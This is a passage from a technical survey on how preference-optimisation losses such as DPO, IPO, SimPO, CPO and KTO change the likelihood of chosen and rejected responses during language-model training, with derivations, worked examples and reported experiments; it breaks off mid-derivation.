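
IPO looks much safer in five of the six rows, but probably not because of its target. With $\tau$ at 0.01, the target was 50, and reaching it would multiply the odds of the chosen token over the rejected one by about 5 × 10²¹.

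The learning rate is a more likely explanation. Higher rates made IPO unstable, so Razin and colleagues used a rate ten times lower than for DPO. Their optimizer, RMSProp, divides each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size, so the learning rate largely determines how far the parameters move at each step. A hundred steps of IPO may therefore be equivalent to only about ten steps of DPO.

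The tokens that gained probability fit this explanation. In Llama-3-8B, "Yes" gained 0.53 in the first five steps of DPO and then collapsed. Under IPO it had gained 0.50 after 25 steps and 0.48 after 100, so these runs may have ended before the collapse. The one pair that collapsed under IPO, "No" over "Never" in OLMo-1B, had reached almost the same state after 100 steps as under DPO after 25. The tokens "no" and "No" with a leading space had gained 0.94 and 0.06 under IPO, compared with 0.90 and 0.09 under DPO.

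Displacement in this pair was benign by the end of training, but not earlier. After 25 steps of IPO, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.50 on average, even though the model was being trained to say "No". In the other five pairs, the chosen token's probability rose by an average of 0.48 to 0.91 from start to finish, so they show no displacement under the before-and-after definition.

Razin and colleagues also tried higher values of $\tau$, which lower the target, but the log-probabilities then hardly changed during training. A target low enough to prevent displacement may therefore also prevent much of the learning, at least in this setup.

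### IPO on full responses

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues repeated their test of the CHES similarity score with IPO on AlpacaFarm, a set of 9,691 human preference pairs. As with DPO, the chosen responses lost more probability in groups of pairs with higher scores. This is expected, since the score depends on the model and the pair but not on the loss.

The refusal experiment allows a closer comparison because both losses used the same learning rates on the original pairs. The table gives the change in the log-probability of the chosen responses, averaged over three runs. The original pairs consist of the models' own answers, and in most pairs both answers are refusals. The human-labelled pairs contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, both taken from various other models.

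| Training setup | Gemma-2B, DPO | Gemma-2B, IPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | −59.2 | −73.4 | −48.1 | −65.9 |
| Original pairs, extra term for the chosen response | +20.2 | +10.1 | +28.6 | +20.3 |
| 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores | −45.7 | −45.9 | −27.7 | −29.2 |
| Human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +27.4 | +24.9 | +26.2 |

On the original pairs, the chosen responses lost even more probability under IPO than under DPO. The difference may be due to chance, since the standard deviation across runs was about 20 for Llama-3-8B. The choice of pairs and the extra term clearly mattered more than the choice between DPO and IPO. Like DPO, IPO made the models refuse less often, and filtering the pairs reduced this effect for both.

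These results also show that the target margin does little to determine the level of the probabilities. IPO's target was to widen the margin by 50, and the log-probability of Gemma-2B's chosen responses fell by 73. If a pair reached the target after such a fall, the log-probability of its rejected response would have fallen by about 123.

The extra term needed a coefficient of 1,000 under IPO, instead of 0.1 or 1. IPO's starting weight of 100 is 2,000 times DPO's 0.05, so a term that easily outweighs DPO's downward push would be negligible in IPO. Anyone who adds such a term to prevent displacement has to retune its coefficient for each loss.

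### SimPO and the length of responses

SimPO replaces each log-probability with its average per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y^+|$ and $|y^-|$ are the numbers of tokens and $\gamma$ is the target. It is a looser target than IPO's, because the push only weakens around it and never reverses. If $u$ stands for the difference between the first two terms in the bracket, the weights are

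$$d_w = \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\,\sigma(\gamma - u), \qquad d_l = \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\,\sigma(\gamma - u)$$

The shared factor cancels in their ratio:

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = \frac{|y^-|}{|y^+|}$$

SimPO therefore gives the chosen response more weight than the rejected one when the rejected one is longer. The next table applies this to the example with gradient lengths of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.7, keeping the rejected weight at 1.

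| Chosen length | Rejected length | Weight ratio | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 2 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| 150 | 150 | 1 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.5 | −0.9 | −3.3 |

When the chosen and rejected responses are equally long, SimPO behaves like DPO. When the rejected response is twice as long as the chosen one, the ratio falls inside the disentanglement band, and the chosen response gains probability. When the chosen response is twice as long as the rejected one, it loses more than twice as much probability as under DPO.

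The last row is somewhat artificial, because a response's gradient tends to grow with its length. If the gradient's norm were exactly proportional to length, a chosen response of 200 tokens would have the gradient of norm 2, and a rejected one of 100 tokens the gradient of norm 1. DPO would raise the chosen response by 2.6 and the rejected one by 0.4. SimPO would raise the chosen response by 0.6 and lower the rejected one by 0.3. Under this assumption, SimPO's ratio always equals $\lVert g_l \rVert / \lVert g_w \rVert$, the middle of the band. Chen and colleagues have to estimate this value during training for their calibration method.

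Yuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for SimPO, which divides each response's gradient by the response's length. The chosen response gains probability if the inner product of the two resulting gradients is smaller than the squared norm of the chosen one. They expect SimPO to do better than DPO when the two responses differ greatly in length. SimPO does not correct for gradients that differ for other reasons, such as when the rejected response is the same length but has less likely words.

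The correction often seems to help where it is most needed, because the rejected response tends to be longer in real pairs with high CHES scores. In one of the ten highest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B, the chosen response has 210 tokens and the rejected one has 425, so SimPO would give the chosen response about twice the weight.

The same rule can cause displacement in pairs that were harmless under DPO. In one of the ten lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer is a 508-token recipe and the rejected answer is a 16-token fragment. SimPO would weight the rejected answer about 32 times as heavily as the chosen one. The recipe could then lose probability unless its gradient is many times longer than the fragment's or points in a very different direction.

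### Training without a reference model

Dropping the reference model removes less protection against displacement than it may seem to. In DPO and IPO, the reference model contributes only a constant for each preference pair, $M_{\text{ref}}$. This constant affects the size of the gradient but not the ratio of the weights on the two responses, and it doesn't keep either response near its original probability.

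At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so DPO and IPO weight all pairs equally, while SimPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. For example, with $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 0.5, suppose the average log-probabilities are −1.0 for the chosen response and −1.5 for the rejected one. The shared factor $\sigma(\gamma - u)$ is then 0.38. Swapping the two values, so that the model prefers the rejected response, raises the factor to 0.82.

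SimPO also keeps pushing longer than DPO on a badly ranked pair. If the reference model's margin is −50, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ has halved its weight by the time the margin reaches −39, although the rejected response is still far more likely. This is one reason DPO leaves so many pairs in the wrong order. SimPO's push stays strong until the averages are in the right order. If the two gradients are closely aligned, the longer push can lower the chosen response's probability more. For pairs that the model already ranks well, SimPO's weaker push should cause less displacement than DPO's, so the overall effect depends on the mix of pairs.

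### Nine losses on the same data

Yuan and colleagues compared these losses directly. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on TL;DR, a set of human preferences between summaries. Each run used the same learning rate and one pass through the data, with no preliminary fine-tuning. They tracked the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected summaries in a separate evaluation set.

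Besides DPO, IPO and SimPO, the comparison included R-DPO, which corrects DPO's margin for the difference in length between the responses, and SPPO, which sets a separate target for each response. The other four losses add a term that raises the probability of the chosen response. CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF always apply this term, while DPOP applies it only when that probability falls below its value under the reference model. The table shows the overall trends for Mistral 7B.

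| Loss | Extra term for the chosen response? | Log-probability plotted | Chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | Whole response | Fell |
| R-DPO | No | Whole response | Fell |
| IPO | No | Average per token | Fell |
| SimPO | No | Average per token | Fell |
| CPO | Yes | Whole response | Rose |
| DPOP | Yes | Whole response | Rose |
| RRHF | Yes | Whole response | Rose |
| SLiC-HF | Yes | Whole response | Rose |
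| SPPO | No, but scores each response separately | Whole response | Rose |

All four losses that depend only on a margin lowered the likelihood of the chosen response, whether the loss was logistic or squared, and with or without a reference model or length correction. SPPO was the only loss for which Yuan and colleagues describe the chosen response becoming more likely while the rejected one became less likely. Even so, the two likelihoods tended to rise and fall together from step to step under every loss, in both models.

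SimPO's result is consistent with the calculation above. Two summaries of the same post are probably similar in length, which would make SimPO's weights close to DPO's.

It is also unclear whether the falls did any harm. Yuan and colleagues point out that the original pairs of this kind came from models still in training, so the preferred summary may only be the better of two mediocre ones. A model could give that summary a lower probability and still write better summaries. The comparison used one setting per loss, so it shows which direction is typical but not which loss displaces most.

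### Averaged and summed log-probabilities

The IPO in this comparison differs slightly from the one defined above. Yuan and colleagues used TRL, a common software library for preference training, whose version of IPO averages the log-probabilities over tokens. The original proposal summed them over the whole response. According to Yuan and colleagues, IPO's developers later said that averaging works better.

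Averaging divides each response's weight by that response's length, so IPO's two weights are no longer equal and their ratio becomes $|y^-|/|y^+|$, as in SimPO. IPO and DPO then step in the same direction only when the two responses are equally long.

Averaging also makes the target apply per token. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the target is to widen the margin by 5 in total in the summed version and by 5 per token in the averaged version, or 500 for two responses of 100 tokens. If the chosen response starts at an average of −1 per token, it can rise by at most 1, since a log-probability cannot exceed zero. The rejected response would then have to fall by at least 4 per token, which makes its tokens about 55 times less likely on average. At this setting, the target is unlikely to stop training early enough to prevent displacement.

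Per-token averages also make curves from different losses hard to compare. A fall of 0.1 in log-probability per token looks negligible on a plot, but over a 200-token response it adds up to 20, which makes the response almost 500 million times less likely. For a single response, the average and the sum always move in the same direction, but over a dataset they can move in opposite directions. If the log-probability of one 10-token chosen response rises by 5 and that of another with 200 tokens falls by 20, the mean change in the sum is −7.5, which counts as displacement under the standard definition, while the mean change in the per-token average is +0.2.

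### Later measurements

Chen and colleagues measured both losses again in 2026 on UltraFeedback. In Pythia-410M, IPO's weight ratio repeatedly fell below the disentanglement band, and the chosen and rejected responses both lost probability, as under DPO. SimPO stayed closer to the band and gave mixed results. In Pythia-2.8B, chosen responses lost probability over long stretches of training under DPO, IPO and SimPO.

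They describe the failures as more pronounced in the larger model, but size may not be the cause. They trained all of the smaller model's parameters at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷, but trained only a small set of added parameters for the larger model, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

The three losses also led to similar benchmark scores. Pythia-2.8B averaged 26.9 across four benchmarks after DPO, 26.7 after IPO and 26.5 after SimPO. When Chen and colleagues rebalanced the weights during training, the averages rose to 28.8, 29.0 and 28.8.

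SimPO scored 36.4 on Mistral-7B with or without rebalancing, close to the model's score of 36.1 before preference training. DPO scored 24.3 after one training pass but 36.8 after two, so the lower score is poor evidence that SimPO is safer.

A lower probability for the chosen response can be useful. Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied how likelihood relates to performance in methods such as DPO and IPO. Models that gave the responses a higher likelihood memorised factual patterns better. A slightly lower likelihood tended to make outputs more diverse and help the model generalise to new situations.

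Past some point the extra diversity does harm, and Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs based on the model's $k$ most likely tokens at each position. The first is a fall in the entropy over these tokens, which means that probability is concentrating on a few of them, as the squeezing effect would cause. The second is a fall in their total probability, which means that probability is moving to tokens that had been unlikely. Squeezing would raise this total, so a developer who watches only for overconfident predictions could miss the second sign. Developers can compute both signs from the model's predictions during training, without a reference model, and both reliably indicated declining performance in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

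## Ranking losses and losses that score each response separately

DPO and IPO give equal weight to raising the chosen response's probability and lowering the rejected one's, and SimPO weights them differently only when their lengths differ. Several other losses can give the chosen response more weight. Ranking losses such as SLiC-HF add a term that always pushes up the probability of a good response, while KTO, DIL and DDRO score each response separately. Both designs make displacement less likely but don't prevent it entirely, and putting enough weight on the chosen response can raise the rejected one's probability too.

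### Hinge losses with a likelihood term

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained summarization models with a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the margin is large enough:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max(0,\ \delta - M_\theta) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

The first term pushes the two responses apart with constant strength while the margin is below $\delta$, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1, and then switches off. The second term never switches off. It raises the probability of a text $y_{\text{ref}}$ at every step, with strength $\lambda$. If that text is the chosen response, the weights are

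$$d_w = \mathbf{1}[M_\theta < \delta] + \lambda, \qquad d_l = \mathbf{1}[M_\theta < \delta]$$

The likelihood term increases the chosen weight and does not change the rejected weight. The table shows the effect on the earlier example, where the gradients have lengths of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.7.

| Hinge | λ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0 | −0.4 | −2.6 | +2.2 |
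| On | 0.5 | +0.1 | −1.9 | +2.0 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the chosen response gains probability whether the hinge is on or off. But when the hinge is off, the likelihood term raises the rejected response's probability even more, so the margin shrinks until the hinge switches on again. If the gradients stayed the same, the margin would settle near $\delta$, with the hinge on for about 9% of steps and both responses gaining probability at the same rate.

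Zhao and colleagues tried two texts as $y_{\text{ref}}$: the best of eight summaries sampled from the model, which is a natural chosen response, and the reference summary from the original fine-tuning data. With the reference summary, the weights on the pair remain equal, as in DPO, and the extra term protects the chosen response only to the extent that the gradients of the two texts overlap. The choice of $y_{\text{ref}}$ hardly affected quality. In both cases, a separate ranking model preferred the trained model's summaries to the reference summaries about 86% of the time.

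*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) ranks several responses to a prompt at once. It compares every pair by average log-probability per token, penalizes only the pairs in the wrong order, with no margin, and adds ordinary training on the best response. In the paper's formula, the likelihood term sums over tokens, while the ranking term averages over them. For two misordered responses of 100 tokens each, the chosen response has a weight of 1.01 and the rejected response 0.01, a ratio of 101. If an implementation averaged the likelihood term as well, the ratio would be 2. Chen and colleagues leave length out of their formula for RRHF's weights, so their formula does not show this difference.

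### What each term contributes

Without its likelihood term, SLiC-HF gives the two responses in a pair equal weight while the hinge is active. Like IPO, it therefore steps in the same direction as DPO until the margin reaches its target. A pair whose margin is already large enough causes no displacement of its own. Without its likelihood term, RRHF would have the same weight ratio as SimPO and would ignore every pair that the model already ranks correctly.

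In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses, but adding such a term to DPO raised it instead. In the comparison by Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, every loss that included such a term made the chosen summaries more likely.

The ranking term matters for quality. When the RRHF team removed it, the average reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14. That drop of 0.11 is larger than the 0.04 range across three repeated runs of a similar setup. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on only the best sampled summaries won 65% of comparisons with the reference summaries, about 20 percentage points less than SLiC-HF. Length may explain part of that gap, since SLiC-HF's summaries averaged 37.5 words and the fine-tuned model's averaged 28. But human raters also preferred SLiC-HF, choosing its summary as the best of four 73% of the time, compared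 with 5% for the fine-tuned model.

### CPO

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, developed for machine translation, replaces the hinge with DPO's logistic function and drops the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta M_\theta) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

$$d_w = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta M_\theta) + \lambda, \qquad d_l = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta M_\theta)$$

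Xu and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, so the rejected weight never exceeds 0.1 and the chosen weight is always above 1. The ratio of chosen to rejected weight is 21 at a margin of zero and cannot fall below 11. The disentanglement band in the running example ends at 2.86, so CPO would raise the likelihood of both responses in that example. With a gradient length ratio of 2, a weight ratio of 21 falls inside the band only if the cosine between the gradients is below about 0.095.

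Xu and colleagues tested each term by leaving it out, and translation quality fell in both cases. For translations out of English, the original model scored 82.66 on one automatic measure, compared with 82.42 after fine-tuning on the chosen translations alone, 82.07 after DPO and 85.74 after CPO. Adding the likelihood term to DPO also improved quality significantly. This fits the idea that DPO was making good translations less likely, but they measured quality in this test, not log-probabilities. The term could also have helped by teaching the model better translations.

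At the far end of this family is a loss with no negative gradient at all. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, propose MMPO, which gives each response a score $s$, equal to its log-probability plus a constant. Their printed code adds two terms:

$$-\log\left(e^{s_+} + e^{s_-}\right) - \log \sigma(s_+ - s_-) = -s_+$$

The rejected response cancels out, leaving ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response ($d_w = 1$, $d_l = 0$). Najafi and Fyshe report that MMPO is more stable than DPO and SimPO when $\beta$ changes. In the printed code, $\beta$ affects only the constants, so it cannot change the gradient.

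### Ranking more than two responses

In a list of ranked responses, each one except the first and last is better than some and worse than others, so a ranking loss can push it both up and down. With RRHF's hinge loss, these pushes can be counted. In a list of six, the third response is better than three others and worse than two. If the model ranked the whole list in reverse order, every comparison would be active, and the third response would receive three pushes up and two down. Its net weight would be one upward push divided by its length.

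A smoother alternative is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. It picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, combine it with DPO's score, $s_i = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x))$. If the responses are numbered from best to worst, the probability of the correct ranking is

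$$\prod_{k=1}^{N-1} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

Let $q_k(i) = e^{s_i}/\sum_{j \ge k} e^{s_j}$ be the probability of picking response $i$ at stage $k$. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the product, and differentiating it gives the net weight on the log-probability of response $i$:

$$w_i = \beta\left(1 - \sum_{k=1}^{i} q_k(i)\right)$$

The loss pushes a response up at the stage where it should win and down at every stage where it should lose. For the last response, $q_N(N) = 1$ cancels the 1 in its weight, so the weight is always negative. The weights sum to zero, and with two responses they reduce to DPO's.

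At the start of training, all scores are zero. With three responses, each has a probability of 1/3 at the first stage, and the remaining two have 1/2 each at the second. Leaving out $\beta$, the best response has a weight of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The middle one gets −1/3 from the first stage, where it should lose, and +1/2 from the second, where it should win, for a total of +1/6. The worst gets −1/3 − 1/2 = −5/6.

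A positive net weight doesn't guarantee a gain. The change in each log-probability is the sum of all three weights, each multiplied by the inner product of the two gradients. Suppose that every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.7:

| Response | Gradient length | Net weight | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Middle | 1.5 | +0.17 | −0.68 |
| Worst | 2 | −0.83 | −2.05 |

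The gaps between the responses widen as intended, but all three become less likely, including the two that the loss pushes up. The middle response's weight can also change sign. If its $e^{s}$ grows to twice that of each other response, the weight becomes −1/6.

Training on a ranked list can also lower the probability of the best response when each response is a single token with its own free logit, whereas training on a preference pair always raises the chosen token in that setting. For example, late in training, the best of three tokens may be far ahead on score while the other two are tied. The weights are then about 0, +1/2 and −1/2. If the tokens' probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, a step of size 1 (with $\beta = 1$) lowers the best token to 0.52, because the middle token gains more than the worst one loses. The best token may still be far above its starting probability, so this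 is not necessarily displacement by the before-and-after definition.

Other listwise losses weight responses differently. *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes PRO and LiPO as training directly on the Plackett–Luce likelihood, with LiPO weighting each pair by its contribution to a ranking metric. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) uses numerical rewards instead of ranks. It converts the rewards into target shares that add up to one, and weights each response by its target share minus its current share. If three responses have targets of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each starts with a share of 1/3, so the loss pushes the middle response down slightly, whereas Plackett–Luce would push it up.

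Yamashita and colleagues avoid ranking responses that have no clear order. They compare programs by the tests each one passes, and count one as better only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. In their example, one of three programs passes a test that the others fail, but fails tests that the others pass. It can't be ranked against either of them, so its weight is zero and the loss reduces to DPO on the remaining two. Training on those two can still change its probability through shared parameters.

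Measurements of how a listwise loss changes each ranked response's probability are hard to find. Chen and colleagues leave data with several responses per prompt to future work, so the examples above are predictions for a single small step.

### A separate loss for each response

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), DIL (direct imitation learning) and DDRO (direct density ratio optimization) score each response separately instead of using the margin. Each loss adds one function of the chosen response's log-probability to another function of the rejected response's log-probability. KTO and DDRO need only responses labelled good or bad, not pairs.

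Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities relative to the reference model. The table gives the weights that Chen and colleagues derive, including those for three versions of DIL. For KTO, $\sigma'(u) = \sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, and the ratios hold when the constants $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ are equal.

| Loss | Chosen weight | Rejected weight | Ratio at the start | Ratio at a = −1, b = −3 |
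|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | λ_w σ′(−a) | λ_l σ′(b) | 1 | 4.4 |
| DIL-BCE | σ(−a) | σ(b) | 1 | 15 |
| DIL-UKL | 1 | exp(b) | 1 | 20 |
| DIL-LSIF | exp(a) | exp(2b) | 1 | 148 |
| DDRO | 1 | exp(b) / (2 − exp(b)) | 1 | 39 |

All five losses start with equal weights on the chosen and rejected responses, so their first step on a pair goes in the same direction as DPO's. If DPO would lower the chosen response's probability on that step, so would they. They differ from DPO later, because the rejected response's weight shrinks as that response loses probability, without shrinking the chosen response's weight.

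In the running example, DIL-UKL lowers the chosen response by only about 0.03 before raising it. The rise begins once the rejected response has fallen by 0.34, when the weight ratio reaches 1.4 and enters the band. The rejected response levels off after falling by about 1.05 in total, when the ratio reaches the top of the band. This example assumes that the gradients don't change. It shows how a separate loss can correct an early dip in the chosen response, but it also suppresses the rejected response less.

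KTO has a weaker correction. Its weights are largest when a response is at its starting probability and shrink as that probability rises or falls. If both responses have fallen by 5, both weights are below 3% of their initial values and their ratio is back to 1, so KTO does little to raise the chosen response's probability again. After the same fall, DIL-BCE's weight on the chosen response has nearly doubled, from 0.50 to 0.99. Chen and colleagues' formula for KTO leaves out a reference value that shifts both weight curves. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues include it, but draw no general conclusion about KTO because the ratio of the weights also depends on $\lambda_w/\lambda_l$, which users tune for each task.

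DDRO's weight on the rejected response becomes infinite when that response's probability reaches twice its starting value, and beyond that the loss is undefined. A 200-token response reaches that point if its average log-probability per token rises by only 0.0035, which updates on other examples could easily cause. An implementation therefore needs to guard against this.

### How the losses behaved in training

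Chen and colleagues tracked the weights, gradients and log-probabilities during training on Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. DPO and IPO often made both responses less likely on the Pythia models, but CPO tended to make both more likely. The cosine between CPO's gradients was small, which makes the band wide, but its weight ratio often reached or exceeded the band's upper edge. The formula predicts that both responses become more likely when the likelihood term is much stronger than the downward push on the rejected response.

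DIL-BCE more often stayed near the middle of the band, lowering the likelihood of the rejected response while preserving that of the chosen one. On Qwen2.5-7B it was already fairly stable, whereas the chosen response's likelihood drifted slowly down under DPO. But using a loss that scores each response separately did not guarantee this result. On Pythia-2.8B, DDRO's ratio was visibly outside the band, and the likelihoods did not follow the desired pattern. Chen and colleagues did not include KTO, RRHF or SLiC-HF in these training runs.

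### Rebalancing the two weights

Chen and colleagues' reward calibration can be added to any of these losses. Let $r = d_w/d_l$ be the current ratio and $r^* = \lVert g_l \rVert / \lVert g_w \rVert$ the middle of the band. Calibration multiplies the chosen weight $d_w$ by $\sqrt{r^*/r}$ and divides the rejected weight $d_l$ by the same number. This changes the ratio to $r^*$ and keeps the product of the weights the same. It changes the gradient of the loss but not its value.

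For DPO in the running example, $r$ is 1 and $r^*$ is 2, so the weights become 1.41 and 0.71. The chosen response now gains 0.42 instead of losing 0.4, and the rejected one loses 0.85 instead of 2.6. The margin grows by 1.27 instead of 2.2, so separating the responses takes longer. For CPO, calibration instead weakens the push up on the chosen response and strengthens the push down on the rejected one.

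Measuring the full gradients at every step would take a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues use only the gradients of the output layer or the last trainable adapter layers. They also smooth the estimates over many steps and limit the correction so that the ratio stays within the band for the current batch. On Mistral-7B, this added 22 minutes to an 11-hour run.

The table shows average benchmark scores before and after calibration. The averages for Pythia cover four benchmarks and the others six.

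| Loss | Pythia-2.8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.91 → 28.77 | 24.26 → 36.44 | 44.80 → 45.28 |
| SimPO | 26.54 → 28.84 | 36.36 → 36.37 | 45.52 → 45.78 |
| CPO | 29.17 → 29.53 | 35.86 → 36.25 | 45.30 → 45.31 |
| DIL-BCE | 28.30 → 28.72 | 36.39 → 36.34 | 43.72 → 45.05 |
| DIL-LSIF | 27.36 → 28.78 | 36.23 → 36.38 | 45.12 → 45.35 |
| DDRO | 29.63 → 28.28 | 16.53 → 36.34 | 45.25 → 45.20 |

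The two large gains on Mistral-7B, for DPO and DDRO, come from runs that had failed. Both uncalibrated models scored 11.66, 29.12 and 22.70 on the same three benchmarks. Models trained with different losses are unlikely to agree to the second decimal unless both gave the same degenerate answers or the evaluation broke down. The DDRO model also scored zero on both mathematics tests, which is consistent with the kind of numerical failure its loss allows, though Chen and colleagues do not identify the cause. After calibration, the Mistral-7B models for all the losses in the table scored between 36.25 and 36.44, compared with 36.13 for the baseline model. Calibration fixed the failed runs, but these benchmarks give little sign that it improved the others.

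In open-ended conversation, the benefit was clearer for DPO. When another language model judged the responses, the calibrated Pythia-2.8B won about 71% of comparisons against the baseline with DPO and 51% with DIL-BCE, which was already better balanced.

The Pythia-2.8B benchmarks also suggest that the desired likelihood pattern does not necessarily mean a better model. Without calibration, the two highest-scoring methods were DDRO, which left the band, and CPO, which tended to raise the likelihood of both responses. Calibrating DDRO lowered its score by 1.35 points. If the errors on the four benchmarks are independent, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.6, so this drop and several of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

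## What the DPO loss leaves open and the RLHF objective settles

The equations so far describe single training steps. A falling probability can also be judged by looking at the finished model that would best satisfy the objective. DPO is derived from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is maximized by a single model with a known formula. That model sometimes gives the chosen response less probability than it had before training.

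### The RLHF objective and its optimum

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to human comparisons, so that it gives each response a score $r(x, y)$. They then train the language model, usually with PPO, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model is

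$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives the change for each response:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y) - \beta \log Z}{\beta}$$

A response therefore gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z$, a kind of average reward over the reference model's possible responses that gives more weight to those with high reward. A preferred response can have a higher reward than the rejected one and still lose probability.

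Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives probability 0.1 to the chosen response, 0.1 to the rejected one and 0.8 to a third response that no rater has seen. If their rewards are 1, 0 and 2, then $Z$ is about 6.28 and $\beta \log Z$ about 1.84. The chosen response's probability falls to 0.043, the rejected one's falls to 0.016, and the third's rises to 0.941. The chosen response should lose probability because, although it beat a poor alternative, it is worse than what the model usually produces. A drop in the chosen response's probability is therefore not by itself a sign of failure.

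The formula also limits how far the RLHF optimum can lower a response's log-probability. $Z$ cannot exceed $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward of any response, so the log-probability of $y$ can fall by at most $(r_{\max} - r(x,y))/\beta$. In Sasaki and Sato's experiment with GPT-2, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 61 on average. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the RLHF optimum would lower a response that far only if some other response had a reward at least 6.1 higher. Under the usual model of human preferences, raters would then favour the other response by odds of about 450 to 1. Very poor training data could conceivably meet this demanding condition.

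### One equation for two probabilities

Under the usual preference model, Bradley-Terry, raters pick $y^+$ over $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives the reward as $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. When this is substituted into the preference model, the two $\beta \log Z$ terms cancel, which leaves the DPO loss. The cancellation makes DPO practical, because computing $Z$ would require summing over all possible responses. It also removes the only term through which responses other than $y^+$ and $y^-$ affected the result.

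In the example, raters pick the chosen response 73% of the time under the preference model. If they label the pair often enough to reveal this rate, the DPO loss is lowest when the margin has grown by exactly 1. The RLHF optimum satisfies this, but so does any model that makes the chosen response 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one, whether the two together have 90% of the probability or a millionth of it. *C2-DPO* (2025) calls the problem underspecified because there are two probabilities to learn and the loss provides only one equation. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) adds that once the difference is large enough, the loss gives no incentive to raise the two probabilities again. If both fall on average, the lost probability goes to responses outside the data, which *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also confirmed experimentally.

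The missing information is about the other responses, not the absolute size of the rewards. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that comparisons determine rewards only up to a shift for each prompt. Adding 5 to every reward for a prompt also adds 5 to $\beta \log Z$, so the RLHF optimum stays the same. RLHF can determine the chosen response's probability because the reward model also scores responses that no rater compared. Those scores can be wrong, and a model trained on them can learn to exploit the errors.

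If the unseen response in the example had a reward of 0 instead of 2, the RLHF optimum would *raise* the chosen response's probability from 0.1 to 0.232. The preference data would be the same in both cases, so no method that uses only this pair and the reference model can determine whether that probability should rise or fall.

### An objective that ignores unseen responses

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that the same DPO loss also follows from a worse objective, whose penalty for leaving the reference model sums over only the responses in the dataset. The model can therefore change the probabilities of all other responses without penalty.

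Let $\hat r$ be the highest reward among the unseen responses. Moving a little probability from a seen response $y$ to the best unseen one gains $\hat r - r(x,y)$ in reward and changes the penalty only through $y$. Setting the net gain to zero gives

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = e^{(r(x,y) - \hat r)/\beta \,-\, 1}$$

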